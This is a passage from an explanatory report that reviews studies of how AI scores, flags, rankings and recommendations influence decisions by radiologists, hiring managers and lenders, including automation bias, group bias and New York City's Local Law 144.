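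Double counting does more harm than giving the software too little weight. A radiologist who only underweights the software's estimate will move in the right direction but not far enough, so seeing the estimate can't make her worse off. One who counts the same evidence twice can move the wrong way. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how double counting would affect them, and measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the right answer, 0 or 1. The average error was 0.22.

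| Effect of double counting | Share of readings | Change in error after seeing the AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by how common they are, the three changes almost cancel out, which is why the software seemed to have no effect on average.

This is strong evidence against the second premise, at least for this task. The participants were professionals who mostly considered the software accurate and knew that it had analyzed the same X-ray. The right answers were the opinions of five experts, so a radiologist who noticed something the experts had missed would be counted as wrong. But the results held when the researchers defined the right answers in other ways.

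About 48% of the radiologists were more accurate with the software. Experience did not predict who would benefit, but Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a re-analysis of the same data, found that those with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people change their beliefs after AI recommendations, found automation neglect outside radiology too.

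The study had no group that received a recommendation, so it doesn't show that a verdict would have worked better. The information-only design did leave radiologists free to set their own cut-off for follow-up. Their choices implied that an unnecessary follow-up was about half as bad as a missed condition, so by the cut-off formula they asked for follow-up when their own probability passed about a third. A radiologist who worried more about missing something could use a lower cut-off without going against the software.

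### Dividing the work

It may be better not to ask radiologists to combine their reading with the software's if they do it so poorly. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate whether each case should go to the software alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the software's probability. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 a patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

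For lung opacities, the software should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and should read most of those without seeing the software's probability. The software alone does better than radiologists who see its output when its prediction is confident, but radiologists do better without seeing its output when the prediction is uncertain. The division of cases that led to the fewest bad decisions was more accurate than having radiologists read everything, and it saved $4.90 a patient. Ideal reasoners, by contrast, should almost always see the software's estimate when they read a case.

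In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and the physician Eric Topol also argued for clearly separating the roles of AI and radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

Dividing the work avoids the problem of combining estimates, but it removes the protection that withholding verdicts is meant to provide. When the software decides a case alone, its estimate and cut-off determine the result. If it is wrongly confident that patients from one group are healthy, no radiologist sees their images. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the benefits of dividing the work from readings they already had and did not test the arrangement. Radiologists who knew they would get only the difficult cases might read them differently.

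The Swedish screening trial by Gommers and colleagues used a milder division of labor, in which the software's score determined only whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that this cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant rise in false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, but this difference was not statistically significant.

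The trial compared the whole arrangement with ordinary double reading, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the rule about second readers and how much from the scores and highlighted regions on the radiologists' screens. According to Lehnen and colleagues, the ScreenTrustCAD trial used software as a third reader, as their own German study did, and the two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. This did better than ordinary double reading. The software could not influence the first two readings, and nobody had to combine probabilities mentally while reading an image.

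The software gives a score, not a recommendation, but under a rule like Sweden's that score determines who gets a second reader. Women who score 9 or less get only one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version to 93.5%. So a software update can change who gets a second radiologist even if the rule stays the same. For cancers that appeared between screenings, both versions gave a 10 to only about 45%. Under the Swedish rule, the other 55% or so would have had a single reader.

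### When the software names a finding

Other experiments gave radiologists a conclusion instead of a probability. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to put 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next step. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists thought was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

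| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), even very experienced readers (more than 15 years' practice on average) got more than half of the images wrong when the AI suggested the wrong BI-RADS category. A BI-RADS category is close to a verdict because it largely determines whether a woman goes home or has more tests.

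The figures probably overstate the harm. Nobody read the images without suggestions, so we can't tell from the study how many mistakes the readers would have made anyway. The images that software gets wrong may also be hard for people. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), a survey of 69 physicians, accuracy was lower on images the AI had misread even when the physicians did not see its prediction. A system that is wrong on 30% of images after a perfect start also isn't typical, though testing one is a good way to find out whether people notice.

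In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session, and in the other three they saw "Normal" or "Abnormal" beside each image. The researchers had written these labels themselves, and 12 were wrong. They excluded one radiologist who had guessed what the study was about.

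The researchers also told the radiologists that the patient's record would keep the AI result in one session and that the result would be deleted in another. In the last session, they again said the record would keep it, and they added a box marking the suspicious area whenever the label was "Abnormal". The table covers only the images with wrong labels.

| Session | Cancers missed, AI label "Normal" | Needless scans, AI label "Abnormal" |
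|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Like the labels in Vicente and Matute's experiments, these flags worked as verdicts, because the radiologists only had to decide whether to order a scan. Radiologists who had spotted nearly all of these cancers on their own missed between a fifth and a third of them after reading a "Normal" flag.

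The radiologists followed wrong "Abnormal" labels more often when they expected the AI result to stay in the record (86.0% against 80.5%). Bernstein and colleagues think that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer if a lawyer might later find a disagreement on file, which resembles the pressure that McLaughlin and Spiess describe for judges. The effect appeared even though nobody could sue. In the session with boxes, the radiologists missed fewer cancers even on images that had no box because the AI had labeled them "Normal". The researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, but the box session always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement. With only five radiologists and four missed-cancer images, each figure in the middle column rests on 20 readings.

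Experience seems to protect some readers from being misled by false AI marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans as unremarkable without the marks and 23% with them. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on 30 readings.

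These results are compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists gave the software too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues measured that weight across all cases, whereas the figures for over-reliance come only from cases where the software was wrong. A radiologist who gives the software a quarter of the appropriate weight will still move towards its estimate when it is wrong. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice.

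The experiments differed too much in their images, software and error rates to show whether a stated finding misleads radiologists more than a probability does. Some studies combine the two formats. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, for example, gave trainee radiologists a numerical risk next to an explicit "AI interpretation". Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output to guard against over-reliance. Agarwal and colleagues' results make that less promising, because the probabilities that made readings worse were those near the middle of the range, which should alert a reader to the software's uncertainty.

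*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital records to follow nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. Deaths did not change, but that is weak evidence of whether the radiologists were right to reject fewer findings. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others accepted almost all, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on which radiologist read the scan.

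### When the estimate is biased against a group

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how estimates from a biased model affect clinicians' diagnoses. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or a combination of these was responsible.

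A model gave each condition a score from 0 to 100. For three of the patients each clinician saw, the researchers replaced one of the scores with a biased one. According to Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations, one biased model always gave a high score for pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, another for heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

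Without the model, the clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. Ordinary scores raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and biased scores lowered it by 11.3. The biased scores affected the clinicians' judgements even though the model gave no verdict on treatment.

Half of the clinicians also got an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had most affected the score. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps exposed the bias of the model that overdiagnosed pneumonia in old people, because they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs. Clinicians who saw the heatmaps still lost 9.1 points of accuracy, about two points less than those who didn't, and that difference could easily be chance.

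This contrasts with Adam and colleagues' hotline experiment, where flags from a biased model did not lead people to treat groups differently. One likely reason is that the hotline flag indicated a risk of violence and left people to choose a response, whereas the hospital score addressed the clinicians' own question of whether the patient had the condition. The diagnoses were also difficult, which gave clinicians more reason to defer. And because a heatmap appeared only when a score was above 50, clinicians who saw one were in effect getting a diagnosis from the model as well as an estimate.

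A designer might respond by hiding the biased estimates and keeping the good ones. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and the same three conditions. Each clinician first judged three patients alone. For the next six, one group saw all the model's predictions, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The researchers could hide every wrong prediction because they knew the right diagnoses. They also hid a few correct ones, since no real system would be perfect. The table shows treatment decisions on the conditions where the model was wrong or the system hid its prediction.

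| Treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra needless treatment but not the extra missed treatment. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a hidden prediction was not evidence for or against the condition, yet many seem to have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. The problem was much smaller among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, though they were also more likely to be older and to be physicians.

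Removing an output from a system people already use is different from never including it. If a bank kept "approve" on its screens and removed only "refuse", loan officers would soon learn that a blank meant "refuse".

Some newer studies check whether the software treats groups equally. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The system found more cancers than the first human reader (54.1% sensitivity against 43.7%) and showed no systematic differences between demographic groups. When the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, however, the data had changed enough that they had to reset the cut-off. These results are for the software working alone, so they don't show whether radiologists would respond to its scores in the same way for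 every group.

To find out whether a verdict makes group bias worse, researchers would have to give two sets of readers the same biased score, add a verdict for one set, and compare mistakes across patient groups. None of the imaging experiments described here did that. Adam and colleagues' study is closer, but it used a flag rather than a numerical estimate and included no images.

### How the US regulator classifies the software

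The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device and distinguishes several types. Marking software marks places on an image that deserve a closer look. Characterizing software assesses what a lesion is likely to be, for example by estimating its chance of being cancer. Triage software alerts a specialist to scans that may show something urgent, so that someone reads them sooner. None of these has to recommend a treatment, and Agarwal and colleagues note that most approved tools support a clinician instead of acting alone.

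All three can still change decisions. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier study of software that marks suspected cancers on mammograms, in which a missing mark worked like the label "Normal". When the software failed to mark a cancer, 21% of readers using it recognised the cancer, compared with 46% of readers working without it.

Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, whether it gives a score or a recommendation. For other software, the FDA's 2022 guidance exempted neither risk scores for a specific disease nor instructions to give a specific treatment. A revision in January 2026 was more permissive, particularly towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

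The FDA has also asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can check it. Jabbour and colleagues tried to do this with heatmaps, but clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia when the heatmaps showed that the model was relying on a patient's bones.

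## Hiring: rankings, shortlists and managers' discretion

Hiring managers usually have more freedom than judges or radiologists. Discrimination law forbids them to weigh race or sex, but otherwise they can prefer one applicant to another for almost any reason. They seldom have to explain the choice, and they rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done. This makes hiring a good place to test the third premise of the argument for withholding verdicts, that human discretion is less biased than an AI's verdict.

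### Managers who overrule a test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms bought an online test of technical skills, personality and reasoning. The company that sold the test had matched earlier applicants' answers with their later performance, and showed managers each new result as green, yellow or red. About 48% of applicants were green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they liked.

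The test was informative, since workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it. Hoffman and colleagues could make this comparison because firms introduced the test at different locations at different times. Length of stay matters a great deal in these jobs because the typical worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first few weeks in paid training.

The researchers then measured how often managers made exceptions, which meant hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red one while a yellow or green one did. Suppose a manager has five green, three yellow and two red applicants for three jobs, and hires two greens and a yellow. She has hired the yellow ahead of three greens, which counts as three exceptions. The most she could have made is 19, by hiring both reds and one yellow, so her exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. The average rate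 in the data was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate was associated with tenures 6% to 7% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test did not capture, such as how well an applicant had interviewed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) than at one whose managers often did (the 90th).

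Sometimes a manager passed over a better-scoring applicant and hired that person in a later month, which allows a more direct comparison. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, though that estimate is imprecise. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, so they do not appear to have traded length of stay for faster workers.

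The study has two weaknesses as evidence about discretion. Discretion was not randomly assigned, so managers who make many exceptions may differ in other ways. The data also show who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green applicant had declined appears to have made an exception. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where managers are less likely to run out of greens.

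The study is much weaker evidence about bias against groups. Hoffman and colleagues use "bias" for anything that pulls a manager away from the firm's interest, including a liking for people who share her hobbies and overconfidence in her reading of an interview. Their main results do not compare applicants by race or sex, so they do not show whether a manager who made many exceptions was prejudiced or just a poor judge of people. Some exceptions may have helped a group that the test underrated. If workers from that group left early because colleagues treated them badly, the data would count them as bad hires, which is label bias.

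The result casts doubt on the idea that managers' judgement improves on a test, much as the study of bail judges' overrides did for judges, but it doesn't show whether the managers' choices or the test's ratings were more biased. It also doesn't show what managers would have done with a plain score, since all of them saw the colours.

### Choosing between résumés beside a biased AI

*No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, reports a 2025 University of Washington experiment that tested group bias directly. People recruited online picked three of five job candidates to interview. Four were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers dropped any trial in which a participant chose him. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships of student and community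 groups signalled their race.

Participants had to choose three people, so they had to favour either the white pair or the other pair. They had four minutes for each choice. They made the first choice without AI. For the next three, they saw even-handed, moderately biased and extremely biased AI recommendations, in random order. For some participants the bias matched American stereotypes about which groups hold which jobs, and for others it ran the opposite way. The AI was simulated, but the researchers based the moderate level of bias on how three real language models ranked the same kind of résumé.

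The final analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 choices. The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants each favoured white candidates, for eight well-paid jobs such as sales engineer and eight low-paid jobs such as housekeeper.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: people | Badly paid jobs: AI | Badly paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
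| Even-handed | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Always favour white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always favour the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

In a study described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted only when the bias was total, and then only a little. The article suggests that they may have recognised the total bias but still been influenced by it.

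Wilson and colleagues found little that weakened the AI's influence. Experience of hiring made no clear difference, and people who thought the recommendations were poor still largely followed strongly biased ones. Some participants took an implicit association test before they chose. This timed sorting task, which some employers use in bias training, measures how readily someone links a racial group with high or low status. Taking it first was associated with a shift of about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. The shift also appeared across all conditions combined, so the test may have changed people's own preferences without making them less willing to follow the AI.

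Participants either had no AI or saw which candidates the AI recommended, so the experiment compared the first of Albright's four settings with the third. Testing an information-only design would have required another group that saw the model's score for each résumé, or the qualifications it had matched to the job, without a recommendation. If the scores had favoured white candidates by the same margin, participants might have followed them just as closely.

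The experiment seems to support the third premise, because people without AI chose white and other candidates at about the same rate. But its design makes that result less reassuring. The candidates were nearly tied, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI break the tie, whereas real applicants differ more. The résumés also stated race openly, in lines such as "Black Student Union", and participants knew that researchers were watching. Wilson and colleagues cite Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment, in which employers called back résumés with white-sounding names 50% more often than the same résumés with Black-sounding names. If a recruiter behaves like those employers, ignoring a biased AI would not make their choices unbiased.

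### When AI interviews and people decide

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied an AI that gathered evidence and left the judgement to recruiters. A recruitment company in the Philippines received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. It randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the recruiters' interview guide and told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision.

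The recruiter had a recording of the interview, a transcript and the applicant's results on a standard test of English and reasoning. She scored the interview from 1 to 3, wrote a short comment and decided whether the applicant was good enough for an offer. The agent did not recommend anybody, so its output was closer to pure evidence than the output of the software in the bail and radiology studies, which at least gave a score.

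| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI's interviews covered more of the recommended topics (an average of 6.8 out of 14, against 5.5), which may be why recruiters saw more reasons to make an offer. The extra hires do not seem to have been weaker, as Jabarian and Henkel report in the 2026 version of the paper that the hired workers were no less productive. Recruiters were also somewhat cautious when an AI had done the interview, relying less on their interview scores and more on the language test.

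The experiment gives less information about fairness. It mainly compares AI and human interviewers, and the evidence on groups of applicants comes from a survey that only 14% of those invited completed. In that survey, 3.3% of people interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, against 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter. Applicants may find it harder to notice discrimination by a machine that asks everyone the same questions, so the survey can't show whether the AI treated men and women more equally. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company.

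People decided without a recommendation in every arm, so the study can't show what a recommendation would have added. It does show that recruiters can work well, and on a large scale, from evidence alone. The type of job also helped, and Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports Jabarian's view that voice agents probably suit high-volume, structured roles best.

Some applicants also faced an automatic verdict before the interviews. The company gave online applicants an "engagement score" based on how much detail they had provided and dropped anyone below a cut-off, so no recruiter heard them.

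### Why a ranked list is a verdict

Many hiring systems rank applicants without recommending that the recruiter reject anyone. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 100 each from two equally suitable groups, A and B. Software scores them out of 100 and lists them from best to worst. In both groups the scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The recruiter has time to read only the top 20 résumés, so she will read about ten from each group.

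Now suppose the software lowers every group B applicant's score by three points. The top 20 will contain about 13 people from group A and 7 from group B. Even if the recruiter judges those 20 fairly, she never sees the other 93 of the 100 group B applicants, so her discretion cannot help them. The result would have been the same if the software had rejected the bottom 180 applicants outright.

The damage depends heavily on how far down the list she reads. If she read 100 résumés, she would see about 56 from group A and 44 from group B with the same three-point bias. There are few people near the top of the list, so a small change in scores removes a large share of one group. A slight bias in the ranking therefore matters more when an employer receives more applications.

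If recruiters read only the top 20 résumés in a ranking of 200, two recruiters with quite different ideas of a good employee would read the same 20, and neither could apply her own standard to the other 180 applicants. Showing the scores beside the names would help only a recruiter who looked past the 20th.

Recruiters with fewer applications look further down the ranking. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of smaller applicant pools in which people ranked in the bottom half made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time. A ranking becomes a verdict when recruiters lack the time to look beyond the top candidates, so the same software can be information at a small firm and a verdict at a large one.

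Scores can also be unstable. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes the charity's early 2026 tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Identical CVs submitted to identical job listings received different match scores on both platforms. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Both platforms also scored generic CVs written by ChatGPT above human-written ones, even though the generic CVs omitted the names of employers and universities. A recruiter who reads only the 20 top-ranked CVs out of 200 would therefore miss some candidates for arbitrary reasons.

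### 3.4 million applicants, one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues had access to the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The data cover 3,372,132 people who made about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as attitude to risk, altruism and speed of thought. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. Such a model favours applicants who resemble the existing staff, so it could repeat any unfairness in the firm's past hiring.

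The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics turned scores above 0.5 into "recommend" and scores below into "do not recommend". On average, it recommended 58% of applicants for a position. Employers generally received this recommendation or slightly finer categories. Some preferred three categories, often shown as red, yellow and green, and others had applicants sorted into fifths. Bommasani and colleagues had the underlying scores, but they don't describe employers receiving them.

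Managers could ignore the label, and the researchers do not know how managers used it. But each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, far too many to read, and the researchers think employers very likely rejected anyone the software did not recommend. If so, the third premise hardly applies, because no manager exercised discretion over those applicants.

The researchers checked the recommendations against the four-fifths rule, which American regulators use to decide whether a hiring method deserves a closer look. A method has adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all the data, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants, the lowest, was 90% of the rate for white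 applicants, so the recommendations passed.

Pooling results across jobs can hide disparities within each job. Suppose software recommends 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants for warehouse work, and the reverse for jobs in finance. If equal numbers apply for each, it recommends 50% of both groups overall but fails the rule badly in each job. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions were popular, so 25.9% of applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants went to jobs where the software disadvantaged their group. If the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.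 *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an audit of a public employment service, where overall parity across about 497,000 records hid gaps by salary and age.

These figures show that the recommendations were unequal, but not whether they were mistaken, because Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. About 60% of applicants did not give their race, so the true number of affected positions is probably higher. The inequality is striking because pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, and its games contained no names, schools or addresses.

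The study also tracked the same people across employers. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. As a rough guide, if each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected every time. The researchers' comparison uses each position's actual rejection rate, and at every number of applications it predicts fewer people rejected from every position than they found.

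One cause is that pymetrics kept each person's results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. It also used 42 models for more than one employer, so anyone who applied to two employers sharing a model got the same score from both. In an earlier experiment, Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. There, by contrast, being turned down by one company barely affected the chance of being turned down by another.

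Separate judgements are valuable regardless of how good each one is, because an applicant misjudged by one manager may be judged correctly by the next. A shared verdict removes that second chance. In one simulation, none of 939 sampled applicants would have failed all 495 models tested, which is somewhat encouraging. But even applicants who spread their applications widely would need to apply to 25 positions to reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with ten if employers decided independently.

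Showing employers the score would help only partly. Suppose two firms use the same model and an applicant scores 0.45, which is below the pass mark. If the firms see only the verdict, both see "do not recommend". If they saw the 0.45, a firm that was short of staff might interview her. But if her score from the games was wrong, both firms would still be relying on the same error.

### New York City's Local Law 144

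Few laws have tried to define a hiring tool by its effect on a manager's decision. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that gives a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Employers must have an independent auditor check such a tool for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

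The first half of the definition covers estimates and verdicts alike, so an employer doesn't avoid the law by showing managers "0.45" instead of "do not recommend". The city's rules also count rankings as simplified outputs, but not interview transcripts, so a tool like the voice agent in the Philippines would probably fall outside the law if it didn't score anyone.

The second half concerns the weight given to the output. Under the rules, an output substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer that says its managers consider a score alongside interviews and references, and give it no more weight than either, is not covered by the law. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, and the studies of judges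 and radiologists suggest that managers themselves may not know how much a score has influenced them.

The test is awkward to apply to the ranked list of 200. The ranking may be a minor factor for the 20 applicants whose résumés the recruiter reads, but it was the only factor for the other 180. On a natural reading, the employer relied on the output alone to screen out the 180, but an employer that thinks only about how it chose among the 20 could sincerely conclude that the law does not apply.

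Employers mostly seem to have reached that conclusion, or ignored the law. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer that decides its tool is outside the definition does not have to publish anything. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The responsible department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

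A published audit may not reveal much either. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor pool records from several employers, and its worked example seems to merge all the data before calculating the ratios. Merging the pymetrics data this way gives a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, though about one position in ten failed the four-fifths rule for them.

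## Credit: scores that decide without recommending

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay a debt, and the agency that sells it usually makes no recommendation. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, told a woman who had been refused a loan that it only informed its customers and that they made the decisions. Her complaint went to the EU's highest court, which had to consider whether a score can itself be a decision. The fourth premise of the argument for withholding verdicts requires that the remaining information neither settle nor steer the decision. Lending is a good test of whether an estimate settles a decision, because lenders often set rules based on scores.

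### From score to loan

SCHUFA produces a score by comparing a person's data with groups of people who had similar records in the past. The data include past defaults, recent credit card applications, the amount of credit in use and the length of credit history, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026).

A lender then has to turn the score into an action. Suppose a bank's software approves every applicant with an estimated default risk below 8%, refuses everyone above 14% and refers the rest to a loan officer. The officer sees the estimate but no recommendation, so the system is information-only for the applicants she reviews, while the others get an automatic verdict.

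Now suppose the bank uses the model that overstates group B's risk by three percentage points. A group B applicant with a true risk of 6% gets an estimate of 9% and goes to the officer, who may ask for payslips that a group A applicant with the same risk would not have to provide. The officer can still approve the loan. Another group B applicant has a true risk of 12% and gets an estimate of 15%, so the software refuses him. A group A applicant with a 12% risk would have gone to the officer. Withholding the verdict from the officer's screen does not help the refused applicant, because his application never reaches her.

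The same thing happens when one business lends to another. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied suppliers that lend by letting customers pay for goods later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that scores each customer from 0 to 100 on the likelihood of paying on time. The platform calculates the largest debt the supplier should allow a customer with a perfect score, then reduces it according to the customer's actual score. If the maximum were $50,000 and the reduction were proportional, a customer who scored 70 would get a credit line of $35,000.

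Credit2B's credit line is a recommendation, but employers differ in how closely staff must follow it. Some suppliers required staff to follow it strictly, while others allowed small departures, or larger ones with a senior manager's approval. Lenders usually needed the platform's report on file to approve a loan.

### Credit committees in Colombia

An experiment at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses, suggests that a score does not have to settle the decision. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) randomly chose which loan applications would come with a score. The score estimated the risk of default but made no recommendation, which makes this one of the few field experiments on an information-only design.

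At BancaMia, a loan officer visits the applicant and collects information, for example by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunchtime. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then decides. If its members can't agree, they send the case to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information. In the four-month trial in eight branches, some applications had no score, some had a score from the start, and for a third group the committee made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could change its mind.

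Without scores, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. Scores cut that share by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42%. With scores, committees also spent longer on each application, about 5.4 minutes instead of 4.7, and the extra time went mostly to the difficult cases.

Among committees that made a provisional decision, about three quarters of the gain came before they had seen the score, and they almost never changed the decision afterwards. The score could have added little new information, since the bank calculated it from the same file they were reading. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score worked mainly by changing incentives. Committee members who know that a score is coming may be less inclined to overstate a friend's creditworthiness. They may also be more willing to decide a hard case, because they can point to the score if the loan goes bad.

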